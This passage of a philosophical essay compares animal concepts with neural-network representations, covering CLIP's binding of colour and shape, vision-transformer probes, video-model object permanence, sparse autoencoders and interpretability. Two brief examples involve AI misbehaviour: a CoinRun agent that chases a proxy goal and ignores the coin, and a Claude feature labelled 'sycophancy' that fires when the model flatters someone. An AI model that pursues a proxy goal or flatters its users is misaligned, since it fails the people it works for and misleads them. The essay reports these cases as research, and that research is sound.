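The premises can all seem true if the second uses the deflationary sense and the third the robust one, but then the conclusion does not follow, because the two premises are about different concepts. Roskies argues convincingly that the argument fails as she has reconstructed it, though Davidson never put it in exactly this form. Her deflationary sense may also be too easy to satisfy. A lift door that reopens when something blocks it registers a difference between the expected result and the actual one, but it has no concept of belief. Davidson could say that an infant has to recognise the difference *as* a mistake, and that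 looking longer does not show this. He would then need a reason to think that every believer can recognise mistakes in this way. As Roskies points out, a creature must presumably be able to believe things before it can have beliefs about its beliefs.

Couto thinks that Davidson's critics have misread him. On her interpretation, he left open whether animals think and argued only that nobody could ever confirm that they do. This reading would bring him close to Grabarczyk's rule against assuming anything about an animal's ontology. But it is hard to reconcile with a passage that Roskies quotes, in which Davidson calls beliefs and intentions "states a creature cannot be in" without a concept of intersubjective truth.

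### Recombining ideas

In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), Evans proposed the generality constraint, a condition that does not concern mistakes. He argued that if someone can think that *a* is F and that *b* is G, they must also be able to think that *a* is G and that *b* is F. For example, someone who can think that Tom is asleep and that Flora is hungry can also think that Tom is hungry and that Flora is asleep.

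Evans argued that thinking that Tom is asleep draws on two abilities, the ability to think of Tom and an understanding of what it is to be asleep. A thinker should be able to use each without the other. So someone who can think of four cats and five conditions they might be in can have 4 × 5 = 20 thoughts using nine abilities. A creature that had to learn each of the 20 separately would have 20 responses, but no concept of being asleep shared by the four responses to sleeping cats.

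The frog's response to flies seems to fail this test, because the frog uses it for little besides snapping. The experiments with photographs do not show whether pigeons could pass, because each bird learned only one class. Baboons may do better. When researchers played wild baboons sequences of recorded calls implying that one female had suddenly outranked another from a more powerful family, the listeners paid particular attention. They can apparently put familiar individuals into a relationship they have not observed.

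Even so, baboons probably cannot combine everything they can think about with everything else. The philosopher Elisabeth Camp therefore proposed a weaker condition in "Putting Thoughts to Work" (2009), that a thinker be able to form *many* of the possible combinations. This seems sensible, although it makes having concepts a matter of degree. Both conditions have trouble with creatures that have very few ideas. A creature that could think of only one individual and one property would meet Evans's condition automatically, because it would have nothing to recombine.

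### Thinking about what is absent

Honeybees show why recombination may not be enough for concepts. A forager's dance in the hive indicates the direction and distance of food it has found, and bees can combine many directions with many distances. But a bee normally dances only when it has just returned from the food. Camp also requires that thinkers be able to think about things when they are not directly faced with them. Otherwise they can use their abilities only to react to what happens, and cannot plan for what has not happened yet.

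A dog that brings its lead to its owner when nobody has mentioned a walk seems to meet this condition. The bees in the matching task meet it only to a small degree. They have to choose after the sample is out of sight, but Giurfa reports that their memory of it lasts about five seconds.

A critic could say that the dog is also responding to a stimulus, such as the time of day or a full bladder. Camp could answer that a full bladder is not a walk, and that the thought need only be independent of the thing it is about. But conditioning can also produce this independence. A conditioned dog salivates at a bell when there is no food, which looks more like a reflex than a thought about food. The dog would show better evidence of a concept if it could use the idea of a walk in several ways, such as by fetching the lead one day and waiting beside the car another.

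### Classifying for reasons

Glock defends a position between Davidson's and the view that animals think much as people do. As Couto explains, philosophers who take this position accept that creatures without language have thoughts and concepts, but hold that these differ in kind from those of human adults. Glock holds that animals can have simple thoughts of the sort they can express in behaviour. Murphy recalls a similar remark by Ludwig Wittgenstein, that a dog can expect its master to beat it, but not to beat it *tomorrow*. A dog can cower now, but it is hard to see what it could do to show that it expected a beating the next day.

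Glock also separates classifying things from merely responding to them differently. A litmus strip turns red in acid without classifying liquids. A creature classifies things only if their features are its reason for treating them differently, and not just the cause of its response. A chimpanzee looking for a stick to fish for termites may try a thick one, discard it and choose a thinner one. Its reason for discarding the first stick seems to be that it was too thick. If Murphy is right, the wasp on the orchid has no such reason for what it does.

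It is hard to tell from behaviour alone whether an animal has a reason for what it does. We can usually ask people why they put something in one pile and not another, but a chimpanzee that hesitates between two sticks might be weighing them up or just caught between two equally strong responses. Roskies thinks that animals show practical rationality whenever they pursue goals by suitable means, with or without language. That is a reasonable account of acting for reasons in general. But a pigeon that pecks at pictures of trees to get grain also meets this standard, so Glock's condition must require more if it is to separate classification from trained discrimination. The chimpanzee's readiness to change its choice when the stick turns out to be wrong seems to be what matters.

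### Noticing mistakes and correcting them

When an ant dies, its body begins to give off oleic acid, and other ants carry it out to the refuse pile. If an experimenter dabs oleic acid on a live ant, the others carry it out too, even while it struggles. The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Hauser used this example in 1991 to argue that an animal can reliably tell dead members of its species from live ones without having a concept of death. The ants respond to one chemical, and nothing else about the struggling ant changes their response.

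Allen later suggested, in "Animal Concepts Revisited" (1999), that it is reasonable to credit an animal with a concept of X if it meets three conditions:

1. It systematically discriminates some Xs from things that are not Xs.
2. It can detect some of its own errors in doing so.
3. It can learn to discriminate better as a result.

On this view, an animal that can find out it was wrong must have some grasp of X beyond the cue it first responded to. A cat might pounce on a leaf that moves like a mouse, sniff it and walk away. If it later ignores leaves that move that way, it has met all three conditions without anyone rewarding or punishing it. It needs neither language nor thoughts about its own beliefs to do this, so this standard is much easier to meet than Davidson's.

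The pigeons are a difficult case because they seem to learn from their errors. A bird that pecks at a picture of celery gets no grain and gradually learns not to peck at celery. But it has discovered only that no grain comes. Unlike the cat, which can check the leaf for signs of a mouse, the bird cannot check the picture for signs of a tree that it missed.

One could still describe the cat as having two separate discriminations, one that makes it pounce on things that move in a certain way and another that makes it lose interest in things that smell of leaf. On that description, only the observer counts the pounce as an error. This is a possible account of a single pounce, but it is less convincing if the cat corrects itself in both directions, for example by returning to a still, scentless lump when it hears a squeak. Sight, smell and sound then seem to be evidence about one question.

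### Concepts without objects

Suppose a creature has only occasion sentences such as "Rain", "Chill" and "Mouse". It cannot meet Evans's condition in its original form, because it has no thoughts about an individual *a* or *b*. Nor can it meet Davidson's in the robust sense, which requires attributing a false belief to someone. The other conditions are less demanding, and rain is the clearest example.

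A cat might hear water dripping from a gutter, run for the porch, and come out again when it notices that the air and the ground are dry. If it ignores the gutter after several such evenings, it has detected its errors about rain and learned from them, although there is no object it was wrong about. Its reason for running can simply be that it is raining. It can also combine rain with other features if it treats cold rain differently from warm rain and a cold wind differently from a warm one. To think about rain on a dry day, it would need memory or foresight, which a list of responses to the present scene does not provide, but this would still not require the cat to think of objects.

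So there could be creatures with concepts and no ontology. For "Mouse" the position is less secure. Suppose that the cat sees two lumps in the straw and that one of them looks like a mouse. It sniffs the other lump, which smells of rubber. This gives the cat no reason to change its mind about the first lump. To correct its mistakes about mice, it must connect the smell with the right look:

| Condition | "Rain" | "Mouse" |
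|---|---|---|
| Davidson's, in the robust sense | No | No |
| Davidson's, in the deflationary sense | Yes | Yes |
| Evans's recombination of individuals and properties | No | No |
| Recombination of features only | Yes | Yes |
| Use when the thing is absent | With memory or foresight | With memory or foresight |
| Classifying for a reason | Yes | Yes |
| Detecting and correcting errors | Yes | Reliably only if there is one candidate |

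The cat could tell the two lumps apart by their places, as long as they stay still. If they run about and cross paths before it can sniff them, the cat has to follow one lump from seeing it to smelling it. This does not require pronouns or quantifiers, so Quine could still say that the cat takes no objects to exist. But a concept of mouse that a cat can correct in a barn full of moving animals depends on being able to keep track of bodies, while a concept of rain does not.

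## Testing trained networks for objects

Researchers can ask many of the same questions about a neural network as about a cat. A network that labels photographs can tell mice from leaves, although it has never followed a moving mouse. It acquires this ability through training rather than from hand-written rules. An experimenter can record all of the network's internal activity, which is impossible with a cat, and can often find out which pictures it was trained on.

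### How a network learns the label "mouse"

An image classifier is a network that assigns labels to pictures. Engineers typically train one like this:

1. People label a large collection of photographs, for example as "mouse", "rat" or "ball".
2. A computer turns a photograph into a list of numbers and passes them through many layers of arithmetic. The last layer gives one score for each label.
3. A formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one.
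4. The training program looks up the probability of the correct label and slightly adjusts the network's internal settings, called weights, to make that probability higher.
5. The program does the same with the other photographs, usually many times over.

If *z* stands for a label's score, the usual formula for the probability of "mouse" is:

p(mouse) = e^*z*(mouse) / (e^*z*(mouse) + e^*z*(rat) + e^*z*(ball))

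Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for "mouse", "rat" and "ball" give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the photograph shows a mouse, the penalty is −ln 0.67, or about 0.4. The penalty would fall to about 0.1 if the probability of "mouse" rose to 0.9. Training consists of making such penalties smaller.

Landgrebe and Smith (2019), in *Making AI Meaningful Again*, describe training as building a statistical model from pairs of inputs and outputs. For example, engineers train a spam filter on millions of emails that people have marked as spam or not spam. The pairs contain only the very simple knowledge of which response goes with which input.

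The classifier's output is therefore a set of occasion sentences. "Mouse" scores high when mouse features appear in the picture, much as the cat's "Mouse" is true when they appear in the scene. The label has no variable *x* to stand for an individual mouse. A photograph of three mice gets the same label as a photograph of one, and two photographs of the same mouse get the same labels as photographs of two different mice. Training doesn't penalize a network for missing these differences, so it can learn its labels perfectly without registering them.

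Under the formula, a higher score for one label also leaves less for the others, so "Rain" and "Mouse" could not both score close to 1 for a picture of a wet mouse. To match the cat's repertoire, an engineer would give each label its own yes-or-no score.

Some networks have a richer output, such as object detectors, which draw a box around each mouse in a picture and so distinguish one mouse from two. But detectors learn from boxes that people drew, so their success shows little about whether a system can find objects without being told where they are. To study that question, researchers have mostly used networks trained without such boxes, and have examined the numbers inside them as well as their output.

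### Red cubes and yellow spheres

OpenAI trained CLIP, a network it released in 2021, on 400 million captioned pictures. CLIP turns each picture and each caption into a list of numbers, called a vector, of the same length. Training adjusts the network so that the vectors of a picture and its caption point in similar directions. To classify a picture, a user supplies several captions and chooses the one whose vector is closest in direction to the picture's.

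*Does CLIP Bind Concepts?* (2022) reports how well this worked for computer-drawn cubes, spheres and cylinders. When a picture contained one object, CLIP's best match among five labels was correct 92 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. CLIP did much worse on pictures with two objects. For a red cube and a yellow sphere, the options might be "red cube", "red sphere", "yellow cube", "blue sphere" and "red cylinder". CLIP scored 31 percent on one set of these pictures, and 27 and 7 percent on two others.

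A system that registered only which colours and shapes were present could rule out "blue sphere" and "red cylinder". It would then guess among the other three labels and be right about a third of the time. Two of CLIP's three scores are close to that. Whole sentences such as "White" and "Cat" likewise cannot distinguish a yard with a white cat and a black dog from one with a black cat and a white dog.

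Further training on two-object pictures raised the score to 87 percent for the combinations in the training set but lowered it to 0.25 percent for a set of new combinations. The network had apparently learned each combination as a whole, like the single sentence "White-cat".

Simple arithmetic shows how a network can represent the features and lose the pairing. Suppose that red is 2, yellow is 5, cube is 3 and sphere is 7. (Real networks use hundreds of numbers for each.)

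| Scene | Add everything | Multiply within each object, then add |
|---|---|---|
| Red cube, yellow sphere | 2 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 17 | 2 × 3 + 5 × 7 = 41 |
| Red sphere, yellow cube | 2 + 7 + 5 + 3 = 17 | 2 × 7 + 5 × 3 = 29 |

*CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) reports that CLIP loses track of which properties belong to which object when matching pictures with captions, but that this information can be recovered from the picture's vector alone. In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) found that this is possible because the vector for a two-object scene is roughly the sum of one vector for each object. They could edit the scene's vector by subtracting the vector for one object and adding the vector for another.

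CLIP does not seem to build the vector for "red cube" from "red" and "cube" by any general rule. When Uselis and colleagues trained a small network to predict CLIP's picture vectors from lists of colours and shapes, its predictions for new combinations usually preserved the separate features but preserved the right pairing of colour and shape at most 20 percent of the time.

The researchers then trained new networks of similar design on artificial scenes with 125,000 possible objects. Networks trained on 30 percent of the objects did worse than chance at pairing the features of unfamiliar ones, while networks trained on 40 percent were almost perfect. A rule based on multiplication described the networks that generalised best. CLIP's failure is therefore due to CLIP and its training rather than to a general limit on neural networks.

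These new networks succeed with combinations that were absent from their training, which shows that they reach predication, the step from "Pebble, and blue" to "blue pebble". But most of the scenes were sequences of symbols, with no edges to find, so we learn little from the result about how a network could divide up a picture.

### Which patches belong together

A vision transformer cuts a picture into a grid of small square patches and gives each patch a vector. Each layer updates every vector with information from other patches. If the model represents separate objects, the vectors should encode which patches belong to the same object.

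Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, used a probe, a small program that makes predictions from numbers inside a network. Their probe took the network's vectors for two image patches and predicted whether both patches came from the same object. It worked best when it multiplied features of one patch with features of the other. On DINOv2, which Meta trained on unlabeled pictures, the probe was right 90.2 percent of the time. Always answering "different" would have scored 72.6 percent, because most pairs of patches come from different objects.

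The probe's results depended on how the network had been trained. It reached 84.2 percent on a transformer trained with ordinary labels and 82.9 percent on CLIP, but only 76.3 percent on a transformer trained to fill in missing pixels. Li and colleagues also took the part of DINOv2's vectors that the probe relied on and shuffled it among the patches. This made the vectors less useful for outlining separate objects, and the average overlap with the correct outlines fell from 35 to 28 percent.

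A probe could do fairly well just by telling kinds apart, since a patch of dog and a patch of chair can't belong to one object. So the researchers made a picture with two identical red cars, a third red car of another make, and a red boat. The probe could largely separate the individual cars in the middle layers, but in later layers it increasingly grouped all the red cars together. The identical cars differed only in position, so the middle layers come close to representing one car here and a different one there. In Quine's terms, that would be enough for momentary objects, though not for lasting ones.

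Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, offers a more modest explanation. Two patches of the same object usually lie close together, so a probe can score well by linking neighbours. Singal measured how the probability of linking two patches of one object changes with their distance apart, *d*, and found that this formula fitted well:

P(same | *d*) = *a*e^(−*d*/λ) + *c*

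On a standard collection of everyday photographs, the probability for DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, fell from 0.69 for the nearest patches to 0.44 for patches more than fifteen apart. The length λ was about 5.5 patches, so the part that depends on distance shrank to 37 percent of its size every 5.5 patches. The remainder, *c*, was about 0.43 at every distance.

This remainder seems to reflect kinds rather than individual objects. The probe was 12 to 13 percentage points worse at separating two things of the same kind than two things of different kinds. For small objects in the everyday photographs, the gap was almost 28 points. The probe is therefore likely to go wrong with two mice huddled together. It is also likely to miss that the head and tail of a cat stretched across the whole picture belong to one animal.

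Singal concludes that the signal combines local coherence with a weaker sense of kind. This combination describes "mouse around here" well, and it fits Strawson's feature-placing better than it fits individuation. It does not fully explain why the middle layers kept the identical cars apart, but that result came from a single constructed picture, and the average over thousands of ordinary photographs should count for more.

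A different way of measuring binding gives a higher figure. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, distinguish two lists for each scene. One records which features are present, such as red, blue, square and circle. The other records which combinations are present, such as a red square and a blue circle. Binding is the information a network holds about the second list, and they also measured how much of it goes beyond the first:

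binding beyond features = I(O; Z) − I(F; Z)

Here O is the list of combinations, F is the list of features and Z is the network's vectors. I(O; Z) is the number of bits by which knowing Z reduces uncertainty about O.

Each test picture contained 18 coloured shapes, drawn from six colours and six shapes. Knowing all the colours and shapes in a picture would still leave about eight billion possible sets of colour-shape pairings, or 32.9 bits of uncertainty. Probing the single DINOv2 vector that summarises the whole picture recovered 42 percent of those bits, while probing the vectors of all the patches recovered 94 percent.

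This helps to explain why a network can fail a matching test and still contain the answer. CLIP matches pictures using one vector for the whole picture, while Huang and colleagues note that systems that answer questions about pictures usually receive the vectors of all the patches. An old failure of CLIP is therefore poor evidence about those systems. But the high figure shows only that the information is available, and the researchers point out that a network may not use everything a probe can find.

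The 94 percent also has a simple explanation. A patch on a red square can carry information about both its colour and the shape around it, so the probe may only have to find a place where the two features coincide. The measure could not distinguish this from representing individual objects, because it defines an object as a distinct set of features. Two identical red squares would count as one object unless the experimenter added their locations to the list of features. The result therefore supports predication within a scene but does not address Quine's case of two identical balls.

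### A ball that goes out of view

A network has to process video to keep track of something that lasts. V-JEPA, a family of networks from Meta, learns from videos in which nobody has labeled any objects. The training program hides part of a video, an encoder turns the visible part into vectors, and a predictor estimates the vectors of the hidden part.

Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, adapted looking-time experiments with infants to test the network. They showed it pairs of clips in which, for example, a ball rolls behind a screen and reappears in one clip but not in the other. They defined "surprise" as the gap between the vectors the network predicted and those of the actual frames, and counted an answer as correct if the impossible clip produced more surprise. Guessing would give 50 percent.

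| Set of clips | All principles, largest network | Hidden objects only, smaller trained networks | Hidden objects only, untrained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntPhys | 98% | 86% | 51% |
| GRASP | 66% | 71% | 54% |
| InfLevel | 62% | 72% | 53% |

Training clearly made a difference, and the researchers concluded that a network does not need built-in knowledge of objects to learn this much. The smaller networks did no better than untrained ones at detecting when one solid thing passed through another. For each principle, the researchers used whichever length of preceding video gave the best score, so the scores reflect favourable conditions. V-JEPA could process clips of only three or four seconds, so Quine could attribute the results to continuity within a momentary present.

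Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, tested more directly whether V-JEPA 2, a later version, retains anything about a hidden object. They made pairs of clips in which a ball moves along a strip of the picture and then either continues or vanishes. They deleted the strip from the network's input from that moment on, so both clips gave it the same information. They checked whether its prediction for the strip was closer to the clip in which the ball continued or the one in which it vanished.

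For one version of V-JEPA 2, the prediction was closer to the clip with the ball in 92 percent of scenes at the moment of hiding. About a quarter of a second later, the figure was zero. For two other sizes of the network, predictions about a moving ball also stopped being closer to that clip almost at once. Results were somewhat better when the ball had stopped before it disappeared. The prediction was then closer to the clip with the ball in 13 to 41 percent of scenes on average, depending on the network, compared with at most 7 percent when there had never been a ball. A program that copied the last visible view would have scored 97 or 98 percent. When a box closed over the ball and carried it away, the prediction contained no trace of the ball.

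A weak trace of the moving ball did remain in the predictions, and one of the three networks kept the ball in its predictions for 1.1 seconds when the researchers also hid most of the rest of the picture, as Meta had during training. The finding still undermines the usual interpretation of the benchmark, because the network that lost the ball within a quarter of a second had scored 84 percent on IntPhys. A network can evidently register high surprise at an impossible clip without representing the ball the whole time it is hidden.

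Training can change this. After brief training on artificial clips with boxes, the network's prediction included the hidden ball in every test scene, up from 5 percent. Its IntPhys score rose to 93 percent, but similar training without boxes raised it too. In another experiment, Xie and Alanwar trained the predictor on ordinary video in which part of the picture stayed hidden until the end of the clip. Its predictions then favoured the presence of a moving ball for about a second. But when Xie and Alanwar compared the prediction with three alternatives 0.8 seconds after the ball disappeared, in 77 percent of scenes it was closest to a ball that had stopped where it was last visible, and in only 18 percent to one that had kept moving.

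Quine's explanation of infants, that they merely expect a present feature to continue, seems right for this network. It fits less well with networks trained on closing hands. The researchers pasted a coin onto an open palm and either left it there while the hand closed or removed it 0.8 seconds before the hand closed. The trained networks predicted different things for the reopened hand in the two cases, even for people whose hands had not appeared in training. "Coin, just now" was true in both cases, so the networks must have used what happened to the coin afterwards. An observer could still describe this as "Coin-in-hand" persisting briefly, since no test required the networks to tell one coin from another.

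In *Training Object Permanence in World Models*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared 14 video generators, networks that produce new footage on request, on 300 tasks that involve hidden or solid objects. In one task, two marked boxes close over different objects, change places and open again. The generator has to produce the second half of the scene, with each object still in the box that closed over it.

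Twenty people compared the resulting videos in pairs without knowing which system had made them. Two commercial systems tied for first at 1724 on the rating scale used in chess. A network that Zhang and colleagues had trained on similar scenes came third with 1680. A 44-point gap means raters would prefer the leader's video about 56 percent of the time. The ratings rank the systems as of late 2026 but don't measure how often any of them got the objects right. The researchers still describe a characteristic failure in which objects vanish behind screens and reappear in impossible places.

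The task with the boxes is still the closest of these to the case of the two balls, because the correct answer depends on where each thing went. But a generator could solve the current version by linking features. If the apple went into the box with the star, the generator need only put an apple in the box with the star when the lid opens. This would not work with two unmarked boxes, because the generator would have to follow one box as the two swapped places. If it succeeded after a long pause, its success would be hard to explain by distinctive traits or by the continuity of the present scene.

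### Learning from a child's view, or a chick's

Networks usually learn from far more visual data than any young animal does, and from different kinds, such as cookery tutorials. Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, therefore trained a V-JEPA network on 472 hours of video from cameras that three children wore on their heads between the ages of 6 and 32 months. A baby who is awake for ten hours a day gets that much visual experience in about seven weeks.

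They tested the network on IntPhys 2, a newer set of clips with moving cameras, changing shadows and more natural obstacles. It scored 50 percent, the same as guessing. V-JEPA 2, which had learned from more than a million hours of video, scored 52 percent. Human participants in an earlier study had scored 96 percent.

The infants and the networks took different tests, so comparing them does not show that infants learn about objects from experience that teaches a network nothing. Four-month-olds look longer at the wrong number of balls on a plain stage, but nobody has shown that they could cope with a moving camera. A network's score can also depend heavily on the test. Another network that Su and colleagues tested, which Garrido and colleagues had trained on only 128 hours of tutorial videos, had scored above 70 percent on the older clips but scored 54 percent on IntPhys 2.

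The head cameras also missed part of what the children experienced. A child who turns her head knows that she has turned it, and she can push a ball behind a chair and go after it. Su and colleagues suggest that networks may need information about movement and action in addition to pictures.

Newborn chicks raised in controlled surroundings allow a fairer comparison. Garrido and colleagues cite Justin Wood's 2013 report that newborn chickens form "invariant object representations" as soon as they begin to see objects. An experimenter can build a virtual copy of a chick's chamber, move a camera through it at the height of the chick's head, and train a network on those views alone. If the chick then recognises an object from a new angle and the network does not, the difference can't be due to the views they received.

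Recognising an object from a new angle is still only a discrimination, however well matched the training. A stronger test would adapt the task in which chicks track identical objects that move between two screens. An experimenter could show a network the same movements, remove the screens, and compare its prediction error when the correct numbers of objects appear with its error when the wrong numbers appear. Like the chicks, a network that passed would have to keep count of hidden things, but would not need to represent which was which.

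## What it takes to say that a network has a concept

A network can reliably separate mice from everything else in a test without having learned the concept of a mouse. If the mice were sitting on straw and nothing else in the test pictures was, a network that had learned only about straw would get the same score as one that had learned about mice. People still tend to say that a network has learned the concept when it passes such a test.

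### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to play it by reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards certain outcomes and makes the moves that led to them more likely. Reaching the coin earned 10 points, and nothing else earned any. In every training level, the coin lay at the far right, beside a wall.

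The network learned to play well, but when the researchers placed the coin elsewhere, the character generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. *CoinRun* (2023) shows an agent of the same kind jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin lies in view behind it.

Until the coin moved, an observer could have described the network as looking for coins or as heading for the right-hand end. The first three rows of this table could come from training, and the last two could not:

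| Situation | At the coin | At the right-hand end | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the level | no | no | 0 |
| Halfway along | no | no | 0 |
| End of the level, coin there | yes | yes | 10 |
| Halfway along, coin there | yes | no | 10 |
| End of the level, coin elsewhere | no | yes | 0 |

In the training rows, the columns for the coin and for the right-hand end are identical, and they would stay identical after a million more levels of the same sort. But Langosco and colleagues found that the network went for the coin far more often if they put it in a random place in just 2 percent of the training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a network trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level went on to find coins anywhere.

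"Heading for the right-hand end" is ambiguous, since the network might have learned to go right or to go to the wall. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making a wall that the character could pass through. The character ran on through the wall all 114 times it got there. But a second part of the network, which estimated how much reward was coming and guided the training of the part that chose the moves, gave its highest estimate just before the wall. The two parts had apparently learned different substitutes for the coin, one going right and the other reaching the wall, so anyone who asks which concept the network has first has to specify which part they mean.

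In another game, the researchers rewarded a network for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem in 89 percent of the cases they counted. Its training had not rewarded shape over colour.

*What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (Demichelis, 2026) compares such cases with Quine's linguist, who cannot tell what "gavagai" refers to. If every wolf in a classifier's training photographs stands in snow, the classifier may use "wolf" for snow. The comparison fairly describes the learner's difficulty, but a photograph of a wolf on grass shows whether the classifier responds to wolves or to snow, just as moving the coin showed what the game-playing network was doing. Quine's problem is harder because no photograph can separate rabbits from undetached rabbit parts.

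### Probes, autoencoders and interventions

An experimenter may not think of the right picture to try, so researchers also examine a network's internal activity. The simplest tool is a linear probe. To look for information about mice, a researcher can proceed like this:

1. She shows the network many pictures, some with a mouse, and records its activity at one layer as a list of numbers, **h**.
2. A computer searches for a list of weights **w** and a constant *b* that make **w** · **h** + *b* positive for pictures with a mouse and negative for the others.
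3. She keeps **w** and *b* fixed and tests them on new pictures.

Suppose **h** has only two numbers, the weights are 2 and −1, and *b* is −3. Activity of (3, 1) gives 6 − 1 − 3 = 2, so the probe outputs "mouse". Activity of (1, 2) gives 2 − 2 − 3 = −3, so it outputs "no mouse".

A linear probe can do very little sorting by itself, so if it succeeds, the network's activity already contained the information in a simple form. A more complicated probe might do much of the sorting itself. But even a linear probe's success does not show that the network uses the information. The labels used to train the probe may also fit more than one feature. If a researcher trains a probe to detect the coin using levels where the coin is always beside the wall, she may get a probe that detects the wall.

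With a sparse autoencoder, nobody has to choose a concept beforehand. As Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) explain in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, it is a small network that learns to describe a larger network's activity as a sum of a few patterns from a long list, or dictionary:

1. The larger network processes a great deal of text, and a computer records its activity, **x**, at each point.
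2. An encoder turns **x** into a longer list of numbers, **f**, most of which are zero.
3. A decoder multiplies each number in **f** by a fixed pattern and adds up the results to produce an approximation of **x**, written **x̂**.
4. Training reduces the penalty ‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + *λS*(**f**). The first term measures the error in the approximation. The second penalises the use of many patterns at once, and *λ* sets how heavily.
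5. People, or another model, read the passages that activate each number and give it a name.

Researchers usually call these patterns features. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) discusses an analysis of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest dictionary in that analysis had 34 million features, of which only about 100 were active at a time. Both text about the Golden Gate Bridge and pictures of it activated one feature, though other bridges could activate it too.

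The network determines what activates a feature, but an observer names the feature, as with the frog that snaps at more than flies. The name may suggest more than the evidence supports. Chalmers mentions a feature labelled "sycophancy" that is active when the model flatters someone. But a person can flatter without having a concept of flattery, so the feature may mark a way of behaving rather than a concept.

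A researcher can find out what a feature does by changing it. When researchers amplified the bridge feature, Claude began to talk obsessively about the bridge. Chalmers also describes an experiment in which Kenneth Li and colleagues studied a network that played the board game Othello. They trained probes to read the board position from the network's activity, such as whether e4 held a black disc. When they altered the activity so that it indicated a white disc there, the network made moves that suited a board with a white disc on e4. So the network was using the information the probe had found.

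Interventions can mislead too. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) reports a debate about whether some interventions activate normally inactive routes through a network, which would give a false picture of how it works. The effects of an intervention can also be surprisingly narrow. After researchers edited one language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower, but it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". Someone who had come to believe that the tower was in Rome would do both, so the edit seems to have changed a set of responses more than a belief.

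In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) defines part of a network as representing a concept if it is active when the network processes instances of the concept, and if removing or altering that part changes the concept's role in the network's predictions. He thinks that networks probably learn some human concepts and some that people do not have, but he finds little evidence that single neurons represent them.

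His definition is useful, but it doesn't define *having* a concept. He means "represents" in the way that the letter *m* represents mass in Newton's law of gravitation, and nobody thinks the law has a concept of mass. Many philosophers say that having a concept requires the ability to discover one's own mistakes in applying it, and a network could meet both of his conditions for "mouse" without being able to discover that it had mistaken a toy for a mouse.

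### How many descriptions fit one network

If features were a network's real concepts, different dictionaries should contain mostly the same ones. Leask and colleagues trained eight autoencoders on GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features. The larger dictionaries contained some features that the smaller ones lacked altogether, such as one for the phrase "make sure". Others represented the same information as features in the smaller dictionaries but divided it differently.

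The researchers then trained another autoencoder on the features of one large dictionary to see whether those features had parts. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into features for scientists, famous people, Germany and words that begin with a capital E, among others. The researchers concluded that no dictionary size gives a complete list of basic features, and they advise choosing the size that suits the task.

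They illustrate one cause with coloured shapes. Suppose a network registers three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six features, one for each colour and each shape, would need two features to describe a blue square, while a dictionary with nine features, one for each combination, would need only one. The training penalty favours descriptions that use few features, so it favours the nine-feature dictionary.

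When only one shape is in view, these dictionaries differ only in notation, and choosing between them resembles choosing between translation manuals. Anyone with the six features can define "blue square" as "blue and square", and anyone with the nine can define "blue" as "blue circle, blue square or blue triangle". But when a red square and a blue circle are both in view, the six features leave open which colour goes with which shape. Researchers can test whether the network's activity settles this, so here the difference between the dictionaries concerns the network itself and not only notation.

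Méloux and colleagues looked for rival explanations in a network small enough to search exhaustively, with two hidden layers of three neurons each. Its task was "exclusive or", which is to output 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One way to do this is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether the first input is 1 without the second, and then whether the second is 1 without the first.

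The researchers found 85 circuits, or parts of the network, that could each do the whole task perfectly on their own. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logical steps, for more than 45,000 explanations in total. The researchers also searched for places in the network where interventions had exactly the effects predicted by one of two candidate algorithms. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

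The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as Méloux and colleagues enlarged the network's hidden layers from two neurons to five. It fell when a network had to learn several tasks at once, which suggests that networks with more to do have fewer rival explanations. The researchers accept that large language models may be different, but they think someone has to show why. They also consider the view that an explanation need only help people predict and control a network, in which case having several would do no harm.

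These findings resemble Quine's claim that rival translation manuals fit everything a speaker would say. But Quine's linguist could only prompt people and watch them, while researchers can also intervene inside a network. They can replace part of its activity on one input with its activity on another and see how the output changes. Such evidence narrows the choice of explanations considerably, although in this small network many incompatible ones remained.

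Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved a more general result about this method in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. To test whether a network carries out an algorithm, researchers map the network's activity to the algorithm's steps. If the map can be arbitrarily complex, then under fairly weak assumptions *any* network matches *any* algorithm. In one experiment, untrained language models with random weights matched an algorithm perfectly. This result resembles Quine's proxy functions, which keep every true sentence true by reinterpreting all the words at once.

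The problem disappears if researchers allow only simple, linear maps, but they may then miss information that a network stores in a more complicated way. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complicated a map to allow. But they found that as training went on, a less complicated map was enough for a perfect match. If a trained network matches an algorithm under a simple map and an untrained one does so only under a very complicated map, the simplicity seems to reflect something about the network, whereas Quine treated a preference for simple translations as a convenience for the translator.

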